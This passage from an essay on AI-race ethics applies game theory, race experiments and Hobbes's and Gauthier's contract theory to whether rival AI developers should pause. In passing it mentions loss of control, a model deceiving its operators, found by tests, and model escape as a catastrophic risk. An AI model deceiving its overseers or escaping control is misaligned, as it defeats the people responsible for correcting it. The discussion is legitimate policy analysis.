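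Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also conclude that the race is an assurance game, but they start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race. Those people expect superintelligence to give the first state that builds it a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman reply that, if so, a rival that sees itself losing has reason to attack the project before it is finished. A system that could defeat any army would also be extremely dangerous if its makers lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's democratic institutions. Winning could thus be nearly as bad as losing, so both states should prefer that neither raced. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game.

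Even if they are right about the game, the trust needed could be anything from slight to almost complete. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It regards these outcomes as equally bad, so it builds. Given the same 10 per cent risk, it would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent confident that China would do the same.

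Their payoff table gives a very different answer. It assigns 10 to each side for joint cooperation and 1 for joint defection. If cooperating alone is worth 0 and defecting alone is worth 2, a state should cooperate when it is more than about 11 per cent confident that the other will. (The printed table swaps the 0 and the 2, which would make cooperation best whatever the rival did and does not match their description of the game.) Most of the practical disagreement about whether to race lies between 11 and 90 per cent, so people can agree that the race is an assurance game and still disagree about whether to race.

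### What companies can see of one another

In all these models, each side chooses only once, but real developers can slow down, watch what a rival does and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two profit-maximizing firms that can do this. Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to advance its capabilities, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and public preparedness, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

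There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster can happen at any time, and the risk at each moment rises or stays the same as the firm moves further above. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit rises with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's at a lower rate β. In this model, pacing means advancing along the threshold at speed *g*.

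The results depend on what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold as valuable to the firms as it is under the actual risk, which may rise. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither firm can do better by changing only its own. The table describes two firms that start level at the threshold. Its third column uses the values α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½ from one of their illustrations.

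| Effective hazard | General condition | In the illustration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing is an equilibrium; permanent pacing is not |
| Intermediate | Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Both are equilibria |
| High | Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Pacing is an equilibrium; permanent racing is not |

The lower limit is the extra profit growth each firm gains when both race rather than pace. If the hazard is smaller than that, the firms think the risk is worth taking. The upper limit is the growth a firm gives up by slowing down alone. It is higher because the firm also loses ground to its rival, so the hazard must be greater to make slowing down worthwhile.

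The intermediate case is an assurance game. Both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a hazard of 0.9, in which a firm with a small lead faces a rival that will always race. The firm would earn 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing, so it races for a gain of about 1.5 per cent.

In the low-hazard case, both firms are better off racing together than pacing together, so it is not a prisoner's dilemma, although it looks like one. This result is possible because the model counts only the firms' lost profits, not the deaths of other people. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms took losses to society into account. Companies that race under a low hazard therefore do so because their shared interests conflict with everyone else's, not because they distrust each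 other, and assurance between them would not help the public.

Pacing is an equilibrium whenever both firms would gain from pacing together and each can immediately see what the other is doing, even if neither threatens to race forever. If one firm pulls ahead, the other speeds up until it catches up, and then both pace again, provided that capabilities have not gone too far beyond the safety threshold. For Alder and Birch, this means that a breach suspends restraint without ending it. But catching up is harmless in this model only because the danger depends entirely on the more capable firm. In reality, a second company with a dangerous model adds risk, because someone could steal a model from either company.

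Secrecy can bring back the prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm's new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time, until it deploys them. A firm that abandons pacing can then race unseen and build a lasting lead. If the delay is six months and safety advances at half of full speed, the lead equals three months of full-speed development. Under an intermediate hazard with a low enough ceiling on the risk, the firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is shorter than a critical length. If it is longer, both would still prefer joint pacing, but each would gain by cheating.

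For this reason Fudenberg and Koh recommend revealing internal progress before deployment, perhaps through evaluators who work inside the company. Their recommendation supports the scheme that Anthropic adopted and OpenAI followed, but it does not show that it will work. Joint racing remains an equilibrium in this version of the model however short the delay is, so firms that can see each other's progress clearly may still race because each expects the other to.

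The recommendation also appears to contradict Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, who treated knowledge of a rival's progress as a danger. The conclusions differ mainly because of timing. Competitors who choose their level of safety once can use this knowledge only to decide how much safety to sacrifice, but those who can keep adjusting can also use it to detect and respond to a breach, which makes a breach less attractive. AI developers adjust constantly, so the later model probably suits them better. But it assumes that firms know exactly how far capabilities are ahead of safety, which no developer can measure.

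### How people play the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant played a company competing with one anonymous rival. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one, for an average of nine.

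Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the participant's group.

Players also earned a few points in each round. Two safe players got 1 each and two unsafe players got 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. In a single round, unsafe play therefore earns more whatever the rival does, and both players do better if both are unsafe than if both are safe. Game theorists call this a deadlock rather than a dilemma.

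The prize and the risk of a setback change the payoffs over the whole race. Two players who are always safe each get half the prize, worth 50, and nine round payments of 1, for a total of 59. Two who are always unsafe would each get 50 plus 18, or 68, but they keep it only if they avoid a setback. If the maximum risk of a setback is *p*, their expected payoff is 68(1 − *p*), so two safe players do better than two unsafe ones when *p* is above about 13 per cent.

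A player who is always unsafe against a safe rival wins the whole prize and expects 121.6(1 − *p*), while the rival gets 5.4. If players can choose only between these two strategies, the maximum risk determines which game they are in:

| Maximum risk | Game |
|---|---|
| Below about 13% | Deadlock |
| About 13% to 51.5% | Prisoner's dilemma |
| About 51.5% to 92% | Assurance game |
| Above about 92% | Safe play is best whatever the rival does |

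The 60 and 90 per cent groups were both in assurance games, but they needed very different amounts of assurance. At 60 per cent, playing safe is the better choice if the rival is more than about 68 per cent likely to do the same, while at 90 per cent a likelihood of 3 per cent is enough. Yet the two groups behaved almost identically. From the second round on, each chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent in the 10 per cent group.

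Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that the 90 per cent group would play more safely than the 60 per cent group, and that a separate test of people's attitudes to risk would help explain their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In one exploratory analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had been unsafe in the previous round. The association was weaker in the type of analysis they had planned, where it narrowly missed conventional statistical significance.

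The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. Among pairs who had both just played safe, players who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often than those ahead, but the difference was significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Among players who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, those ahead tended to choose it more often. The experiment gives some evidence that people respond to a rival's recklessness by being reckless themselves, and weaker evidence that falling behind makes them reckless.

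A more complicated strategy shows how fragile assurance can be. Suppose a player is unsafe in the first round and then copies a rival who is always safe. The player finishes half a step ahead and takes the entire prize. Even with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, the chance of a setback in a nine-round race is only 10 per cent, so the player expects about 99 points instead of 59. Being nearly certain that a rival will always be safe is then a reason to cheat once. A small head start may be just as tempting to an AI developer that believes the first company to reach some capability will take most of the market.

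Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same race to seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, and was 56 per cent for human players. The human players varied more among themselves. The researchers sorted the sequences of play into eleven types and found human games in all of them, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

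It is unclear how well these models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested the comprehension of a different, smaller model, which recalled the rules 97 per cent of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent of the time. At most, their results add to the evidence that payoffs alone do not determine play. Neither experiment bears directly on the duty to protect outsiders, because a setback in this race hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

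### Do developers owe one another assurance?

Suppose Alder and Birch are in the assurance game from the start of this section, and Alder is only 60 per cent confident that Birch will hold back. Alder says it would gladly hold back if it could trust Birch. If Alder could find out what Birch is doing with a phone call, it would be strange to race without calling. A lifeguard who may enter rough water only when a colleague is on the beach cannot excuse himself from a rescue by not checking whether one is there. In the same way, a developer whose restraint depends on assurance has some duty to look for it, at least when looking takes little effort and other people's lives may depend on the answer.

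The same reasoning supports a duty to give assurance. Birch's evidence about Alder comes largely from Alder, so if Alder hides what it is doing, it helps create the suspicion that could lead Birch to race. The people at risk cannot supply the missing evidence because they have no access to either company's computers.

Katzke and Futerman suggest a conditional commitment, in which one side credibly promises to cooperate if the other does. A public statement is a weak version because only the speaker's reputation backs it. Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that good assurance must also be prompt and cover models the company hasn't released. By that standard, an evaluator working inside the company who could report that training had resumed would provide better assurance than a prospectus.

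One objection is that openness gives away commercial secrets and helps thieves. This limits the ways a developer should give assurance, but an evaluator can confirm that a training run has stopped without revealing how the company trains its models.

The objection that assurance can be exploited is harder to answer. If Birch is in a prisoner's dilemma and Alder promises unconditionally to wait, Birch knows it can race without fear of a response. Alder would do better to make its promise conditional, and better still to seek rules that make racing less profitable for both. In a prisoner's dilemma, then, the duty to seek assurance becomes a duty to seek enforcement. Amodei has proposed such a rule, a legal waiting period, and OpenAI has similarly requested shared standards.

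A developer can also abuse the need for assurance by demanding more than it has reason to. Given its payoffs, Alder needs to be only two-thirds confident in Birch, so if it insists on certainty, it is looking for an excuse. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies have opposite defaults, which give them different incentives to investigate rivals. OpenAI has to find out that a rival is careless before it can relax its own safeguards. Anthropic, unless it is clearly ahead, has less to gain from investigating, because evidence that its competitors are careful could oblige it to wait.

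### What if developers disagree about which game they are in?

Suppose Alder and Birch are equally capable and face the same choice as the two states in Roussel and colleagues' model. Alder thinks losing control would be five times as bad as winning safely would be good, while Birch thinks it would be only as bad as winning safely would be good. On the thresholds given earlier, Alder is willing to pause if Birch does, but Birch will race even if Alder proves beyond doubt that it has stopped training.

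Alder would then do better to try to change Birch's mind about the danger. If Alder has test results that show a model deceiving its operators, it has a reason to share them beyond ordinary scientific openness, because they could turn Birch's prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. The two companies could also make an enforceable agreement. Even Birch, by its own estimate, would prefer a joint pause to a race, so it has a reason to accept rules that bind them both.

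The companies could also make the opposite mistake, with each willing to hold back if the other did but believing that the other would take advantage of it. Both would then race without wanting to. However well they communicate, Alder cannot be more confident that Birch will hold back than that Birch wants to, unless something else might stop Birch from racing. If Alder thinks there is an even chance that Birch has the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma, its confidence will stay near 50 per cent, short of the two thirds it needs. For Hobbes, whether such doubt excuses Alder depends on whether the suspicion is reasonable.

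Alder needs evidence of what Birch wants, and Birch can provide some by showing restraint that puts it at a disadvantage. A company that cared only about getting ahead would be unlikely to delay a major training run by six weeks for the sake of safety while its rivals carried on. The 2026 pauses are evidence of this kind, though weaker because the companies had their own interest in pausing. A developer can also say whether it would stop if every rival verifiably did, which is close to what Mowshowitz asked Amodei. Its rivals would learn from the answer whether reassuring it could work.

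## Does reasonable suspicion of rivals suspend the duty?

Alder may have good reason to expect Birch to cheat even though Birch has not yet done anything wrong. Hobbes argued that such suspicion can excuse people from keeping an agreement, but he limited the excuse in ways that matter for AI developers.

In *Leviathan*, Hobbes describes people who live without a government strong enough to control them. They are roughly equal, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with allies. Some attack for gain, some for reputation, and some out of distrust, which Hobbes calls diffidence. Because a few enjoy conquest for its own sake, those who would be content with a modest holding cannot survive for long by defence alone and have to build up their power too. A developer that wanted to win whatever the consequences could put its more careful competitors in a similar position. Hobbes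 calls life without such a government a state of war for as long as people have no assurance of peace, even when nobody is fighting.

### When others will not lay down their rights

Hobbes thinks reason shows people a way out, through rules he calls laws of nature. The first is to seek peace as far as there is hope of getting it, and otherwise to use all the advantages of war. The second is that a person should be willing, "when others are so too", to give up the right to do whatever he likes, and should keep only as much liberty against others as he would allow them against himself. If the others refuse, he has no reason to give up his right, because he would only "expose himself to prey, which no man is bound to".

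People give up rights to one another by contract. Hobbes calls a contract a covenant when one or both sides will perform later and must be trusted until then. If neither side performs at once, and no power over them both can make them perform, the covenant is void "upon any reasonable suspicion". Whoever goes first has only the other's word to rely on, and Hobbes thinks words are too weak to restrain ambition and greed. Where a government can punish a breach, the fear that the other side won't perform is unreasonable, and whoever agreed to go first must do so.

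Suppose no court would enforce Alder and Birch's agreement to wait eight weeks. In the second week, Alder learns that Birch has booked advertising for a launch in the fourth week. On Hobbes's account, Alder doesn't have to wait for Birch to launch before it acts.

Once the agreement is void, it no longer binds Alder, and it stays void even if Birch cancels the launch. But the first two laws of nature still apply to Alder, so it has to be willing to make a new agreement.

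### Fear needs a new cause

Hobbes allows a man to break a covenant out of fear that the other side will not perform, but the cause of the fear "must be always something arising after the covenant made", such as a new fact or some other sign that the other side does not mean to perform. He reasons that a worry that did not stop a man from promising cannot excuse him from performing. For example, a weak prince who makes an unfavourable peace with a stronger one out of fear must keep it unless he gets a new and just cause of fear.

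Hobbes makes the same argument against people who think they need not keep agreements with heretics or habitual promise-breakers. If the other party's fault is enough to cancel an agreement, it should have been enough to prevent the agreement from being made. So if Alder signs an agreement with a company it knows to be unreliable, it cannot later cite that unreliability as its reason for leaving.

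Another passage, in chapter 15, seems to take away this limit. Hobbes says there that covenants of mutual trust are invalid wherever either side fears that the other won't perform, and that people cannot remove the cause of this fear while they remain in the condition of war. Read strictly, this means that general insecurity invalidates such agreements from the start, so the rule about new causes would almost never apply. The example of the two princes counts against the strict reading, because Hobbes says that the weaker prince must keep the peace even though no common power stands over them. It therefore seems more likely that he wanted the rule to apply outside a state as well.

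### The Foole's question

Hobbes gives the opposing view to a character he calls the Foole. The Foole admits that breaking a covenant is unjust but asks whether it might sometimes be reasonable, especially if the gain would put him beyond the reach of other people's power.

Hobbes's answer covers two situations, one where the other party has already performed and one where some power can make the Foole perform. He says breaking faith is against reason in both. He argues that we should judge a choice by what a person could foresee, so a breach that succeeds by luck was still a foolish risk. He also argues that nobody can survive the condition of war without allies. A man who lets it be known that he thinks it reasonable to deceive his allies can find a place among them only if they misjudge him, and he can't plan on that.

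On this reply, suspicion does not excuse anyone who has already received what the other side promised. If Birch agreed to start its eight weeks when Alder finished, and Alder has finished, Birch can no longer suspect that Alder won't do its part.

Hobbes's reply to the Foole is weaker against the Foole's favorite example, a rebel who seizes a kingdom. A company that expects superintelligence to put it beyond retaliation is hoping for much the same thing. Hobbes says that the rebel could not reasonably have expected to succeed, and that others will learn from his success to overthrow him in turn. But the first point depends on how likely success is, and the second might not hold for the sole owner of a superintelligence. Gauthier revised Hobbes's theory partly to give the Foole a better answer.

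### Willing without acting

Hobbes says that the laws of nature always bind *in foro interno* (in conscience), so people must always want them to take effect, but that they do not always bind *in foro externo* (in outward action). People need not act on them when nobody else does, because someone who kept every promise in those conditions would make himself prey to others and bring about his own ruin. But someone who breaks the laws despite having enough security that others will keep them is seeking war.

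The inner requirement demands more than wishing, since Hobbes describes it as "an unfeigned and constant endeavour". He adds that a man can violate it even when he outwardly does the right thing, if his purpose is wrong. If Alder waits eight weeks to sell only because its chips arrived late, it does what the duty requires but lacks the will to comply. A developer that is relieved to hear of a rival's cheating probably lacks that will too.

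Commentators disagree about how much this excuses. Gregory Kavka, in *Hobbesian Moral and Political Theory* (1986), summarizes Hobbes's morality as a "copper rule" of doing unto others as they do unto you. He thinks Hobbes excuses people who break the rules to defend themselves, but not those who break them to exploit people who comply. Jean Hampton, in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986), treats the laws of nature as advice about self-preservation, so an agreement binds a person only while keeping it serves his interests. This makes the excuse wider, although Hampton also thinks that far-sighted people would often find it in their interest to keep agreements. S. A. Lloyd, in *Morality in the Philosophy of Thomas Hobbes* (2009), bases the laws on reciprocity, which requires people not to do what they would condemn in others. On that reading, Alder can use suspicion as an excuse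 only if it has evidence that it would accept as an excuse from Birch.

Hobbes's text supports both readings. He says that all the laws of nature aim at preservation, which favours Hampton, but he also limits each person to the liberty he would allow others, which favours Lloyd. Lloyd's version has a practical advantage for AI developers, because Alder can apply it without first working out what breaking the agreement would be worth.

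### What would count as a new cause?

Hobbes's excuse applies only to covenants, and many promises of restraint are not covenants in his sense, because the company makes them to the public and asks for nothing in return. Hobbes says that a bare promise to give something in future does not bind unless other signs show that the giver meant to part with it. For example, a man who offers a prize for a race must pay the winner, because he let people run for it. A company that attracts staff and customers by promising to pause is in a similar position. If that promise does bind, suspicion of rivals cannot void it.

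Developers can also avoid making a promise. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, reports that Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary November steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. A company can stop an experiment without breaking its word, so the experiment gives its rivals little assurance.

If Alder and Birch do have an agreement to wait, the rule about new causes sorts Alder's possible excuses as follows.

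| What Alder points to | Is it a new sign that Birch won't perform? | Effect on Alder's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Birch competes for the same customers | No, Alder knew this when it promised | None |
| Birch broke an earlier agreement, as Alder knew | No | None |
| Alder learns only now of that earlier breach | The breach is old, but it could not have stopped Alder from promising | Probably enough for Alder to ask for more security |
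| Cedar, which promised nothing, releases a stronger model | New, but it says nothing about Birch | None by itself |
| Birch expels the outside laboratory or books a launch | Yes | Void, if no power can hold Birch to its word |

By this standard, Anthropic could not cite competition as a new reason to cut short the delay to its next model, because, as Lotz reports, Amodei described how close the race was in the essay that announced the delay. Competition was not new in February 2026 either, when Anthropic withdrew its earlier commitment to pause. It had intensified, and a large enough increase can count as a new fact. But Hobbes requires a sign that the other side will not keep its promise, and Anthropic's rivals had not promised to pause.

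A developer will tend to find its own suspicions reasonable. Hobbes admits that without a government people are "judges of the justness of their own fears", but he also says that nobody is a fit arbitrator in his own cause and that people in a dispute should submit it to someone else. When they disagree about the facts, the arbitrator has to rely on a third party as a witness. Evaluators inside AI companies could be such witnesses. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei’s call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's scheme gives them desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. Hobbes would not trust an arbitrator who gains from one side's victory, which is a reason to keep a developer from controlling its evaluators' pay.

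### Is a careful developer really prey?

Hobbes bases the excuse on the right to defend one's life, and losing customers is not a threat to life. Birch's model endangers Alder's staff whether or not Alder keeps waiting. Alder loses sales by waiting, and may lose its independence, but these losses excuse less than a threat of death would.

Alder could reply that it needs its own strong model for protection. Amodei argues more generally that carefully built AI is likely to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. This argument supports using Alder's model to find security flaws or detect attacks, but it doesn't obviously support selling the model to everyone before the test for pathogen instructions is complete.

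Restraint can also set a developer back less than it seems. Amodei considers a six-week delay very substantial. Writing for the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that such a delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. He thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. He expects Anthropic's 14-day waiting rule to have a larger effect, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company keeps to the rule while that research is being automated. These figures don't refute Amodei, because they measure the timing of capabilities and not a company's place in the market, but a developer that says restraint would ruin it should be able to explain how.

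### Going first, and what willingness still requires

If nobody can enforce the agreement, Hobbes does not require Alder to go first and leave itself at Birch's mercy. But an honest endeavour would include looking for a safer way to begin. The companies could divide the eight weeks into stages, with Alder waiting one week and Birch the next, so that neither would risk much at any one time. Once Alder had waited its week, Birch would be obliged to wait the next under Hobbes's reply to the Foole.

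Alder might also hold back without any bargain. Hobbes's fourth law of nature, gratitude, requires anyone who receives a free gift to try to give the giver "no reasonable cause to repent him of his good will". If Birch benefits from Alder's voluntary delay, Birch should at least not make Alder regret it. Hobbes calls a breach of this law ingratitude rather than injustice.

When suspicion does excuse Alder from waiting, it still has substantial duties. It should take no more liberty than its defence requires, so a fear that Birch will sell early does not justify dropping safeguards that place little burden on Alder. It should tell Birch the terms on which it would stop again. Under Hobbes's sixth law, Alder should pardon the breach if Birch repents and offers security for the future. Alder should also help make it safe to wait. Amodei takes a similar view in his September essay, quoted in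 The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He argues that because laws take time, companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" in the meantime.

### Law as a source of assurance

Hobbes writes in chapter 17 of *Leviathan* that "Covenants, without the sword, are but words". Courts will enforce AI companies' leases and supply contracts, so the companies are not in his state of nature. But no American law yet makes them slow down together, so they still depend largely on one another's word about pacing.

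In November, Amodei proposed that Congress supply the missing power. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports his reason: even if most developers follow safety standards, one that does not could put the public at risk. The proposal covers companies at or near the frontier, and has five parts:

1. Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security risks each time they begin to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
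2. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test the models, and the government could block releases, training and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk.
3. Each company would have to admit embedded evaluators, who would check that its safety practices operate as it describes.
4. A significantly more capable model could not help to improve later ones for an initial 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait substantially.
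5. Companies could not train or deploy models past certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The tests and evaluators would give developers evidence about one another, and the power to block would make it harder to profit from cheating. Hobbes thought people needed both. With both in place, Alder could no longer say that waiting would leave it open to exploitation, at least by American rivals.

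The law would not bind China, and Lifland doubts that a slowdown in the United States alone could make the risk very small. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks development should resume only if that fails and China seems determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. This sequence closely resembles Hobbes's first law. It is also more demanding than citing China as a reason not to stop, because it requires a serious attempt at peace first.

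OpenAI proposed two principles for shared standards on the day Amodei's essay appeared. The first is that there should be limits, which can change over time, on how far superintelligence exceeds human intelligence. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and has begun to publish its own figures.

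A common measure could help rivals agree on what counts as a breach. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI's proposal relies on agreement among companies, gives governments no specific role, and does not name a verifier or a penalty. OpenAI calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. For Hobbes, such standards would still leave developers with covenants of mutual trust, though perhaps clearer ones.

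### When the law forbids the agreement

American antitrust law may prevent developers from making even that kind of covenant. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge many agreements by the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a bare agreement among competitors to limit output as illegal in itself, and a safety justification is unlikely to make it lawful. A joint promise to slow down could look like such an agreement. A court would view joint investment in safety research very differently if each company set its own timetable. A statute on cooperative research offers only partial protection.

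In September, Amodei asked for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety. Governments would only have to permit the talks, not take part in them. Constantin points out that the European Union could not grant such a waiver, because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004. Its only informal safe harbour for standards agreed among competitors covers sustainability.

Hobbes says that an unlawful covenant does not bind, so if the agreement between Alder and Birch is illegal, Alder owes Birch nothing under it. Antitrust law is a good reason not to make a private pact, but it is a poor excuse for not showing restraint, because Alder can still wait on its own, admit evaluators and ask for legislation. Holland & Knight notes that admitting evaluators does not require coordination among competitors. A waiver would make promises between the companies lawful, but it would not give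 either company security unless they put those promises into court-enforceable contracts.

### Can developers that block a law plead its absence?

At the beginning of December 2026, a developer could truthfully say that Congress had not created the power Amodei wanted. One candidate was the bipartisan Frontier Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). In September, its Republican sponsor was still hoping for a committee hearing (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By then, President Trump had dismissed the industry's calls for a slowdown. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities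 And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

Suppose Birch lobbies against a bill that would make every developer complete the eight-week test. The bill fails, and Birch sells early, saying that without a law it could not trust Alder to wait. Birch seems to have forfeited that excuse. Hobbes supports this judgement when he writes that anyone who resists peace for the sake of things he does not need "is guilty of the war that thereupon is to follow".

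But Birch could oppose this bill and still accept a common power. It may think the bill is too weak, or so badly drafted that it would punish careful companies. A fair test is whether Birch supports another law that would bind everyone, including itself. Under Hobbes's tenth law of nature, nobody making peace may keep a right that he would not let all the others keep.

Anthropic's draft bill is a harder case. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes an early, private text that would require tests, safety plans and outside reviews, but would also override some state laws on these subjects. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Only the Department of Commerce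 could seek a block, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that federal law should mainly set minimum standards, with states free to go further in most areas.

This draft would create a federal power that does not yet exist, so it would be unfair to call it obstruction. But that power would do little to reassure a developer that is holding back. If Birch resumed a training run before an agreed date, the run might pose no near-term risk of the required size, and in that case the government would have no ground to stop it. A company that lobbied for such a narrow law, and against stronger ones, could not convincingly blame the law's weakness for the continuing race.

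Birch might answer that its lobbying made no difference, since the president would have vetoed the bill anyway. If so, Birch did not cause the lack of a law, but it still failed to make the endeavour that Hobbes requires even of people he excuses from acting. It cannot claim that it was willing to wait if others did, because it lobbied against the rule that would have made them wait.

Even so, losing the excuse would not oblige Birch to accept destruction. Hobbes thinks nobody can give up the right to defend his own life, and he makes no exception for people who helped to start the war. But that right does little to excuse a company facing lost sales. Alder, which supported the bill, can still cite the lack of a law as an excuse if it finds new evidence that Birch is about to cheat.

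## Is it rational to hold back only with those who will do the same?

Hobbes backed up his reply to the Foole with a sovereign strong enough to punish cheats. Gauthier thought people could do without the sovereign. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that even someone who cares only about his own ends has reason to become the kind of person who keeps fair agreements with others of the same kind, including in a prisoner's dilemma. Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, calls this a moral answer to the Foole, where Hobbes's was political. If Gauthier's answer succeeds, Alder has a self-interested reason to wait with Birch before any law requires it, provided each company can tell whether the other would keep the agreement.

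### Choosing what kind of company to be

In chapter VI of the book, Gauthier compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer does what best serves its interests, given what it expects others to do, so it always defects in a prisoner's dilemma. A constrained maximizer gives up the gain from defecting if it expects the others to cooperate, the terms are fair, and it expects to do better than it would if everyone defected. Otherwise it acts like a straightforward maximizer.

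If Alder compares only its two possible acts, selling is the better choice, because it pays more whatever Birch does. Gauthier compares dispositions instead, because other people respond to them. Suppose Birch is a constrained maximizer and can tell whether Alder is one too. If Alder is a straightforward maximizer, Birch won't wait, and both companies sell. If Alder is constrained, both wait and both do better. A constrained Alder gives up the profit from exploiting Birch, but it couldn't have made that profit anyway, because Birch would have recognized a straightforward maximizer and sold too.

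Constrained maximization is different from building a reputation. A company that waits this year so that its rivals will trust it next year is still a straightforward maximizer, and it will sell as soon as it thinks their future trust no longer matters. Some developers expect superintelligence to settle the competition for good. If they are right, only a constrained maximizer would still hold back in the last stretch before superintelligence, because there would be no later round in which to benefit from rivals' trust.

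### How well must companies read each other?

The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that an early version of Gauthier's argument assumed people could read each other's dispositions perfectly. Gauthier replied that people need only be translucent, meaning that others can detect their dispositions better than by chance but not with certainty. He then asked how much translucency is enough.

The answer depends on the share *r* of constrained maximizers in the population, the chance *p* that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and the chance *q* that a constrained maximizer mistakes a straightforward one for a constrained one and cooperates with it. Payoffs are scaled so that exploiting someone yields 1 and being exploited yields 0. Joint cooperation yields u″, and joint defection yields a smaller payoff, u′.

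Anyone can count on u′ when nobody trusts anybody. A constrained maximizer gains u″ − u′ whenever it meets and recognises another, and loses u′ whenever a straightforward one fools it. Its expected payoff is therefore:

u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′

A straightforward maximizer improves on u′ only by fooling a constrained one, so it expects:

u′ + rq(1 − u′)

Constraint pays when the first amount is greater than the second. Removing u′ from both and dividing by rq(u″ − u′) gives the condition:

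p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/(r(u″ − u′))

The first term on the right is the gain from exploiting someone divided by the gain from cooperating. The second term reflects the risk of meeting straightforward maximizers and shrinks as they become rarer.

Alder and Birch's original prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Adding 1 to each and dividing by 3 puts them on Gauthier's scale, with u″ at 2/3 and u′ at 1/3. The condition then reduces to *p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*. If half of all companies are constrained, *p* must be more than three times *q*. When it is exactly three times *q*, with *p* at 0.6 and *q* at 0.2, both dispositions are worth 0.4. Raising *p* to 0.8 increases the value of constraint to about 0.43. Lowering *q* to 0.1 instead increases it to about 0.42 and cuts the value of being straightforward to about 0.37.

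| Share of constrained maximizers | p/q must exceed | Highest q that could work, even if p were 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 9% |
| 25% | 5 | 20% |
| 50% | 3 | 33% |
| 75% | 2.3 | 43% |
| 90% | 2.1 | 47% |

Uzan-Milofsky describes the same pattern in Gauthier's text: constrained maximizers can make some mistakes in recognising one another if there are many of them, but almost none if there are few. With these payoffs, the ratio must exceed 2 even if nearly everyone is constrained, because exploiting a partner gains twice as much as cooperating. A company that cannot tell constrained companies from unconstrained ones is equally likely to trust either, so its ratio cannot exceed 1 and constraint is not to its advantage.

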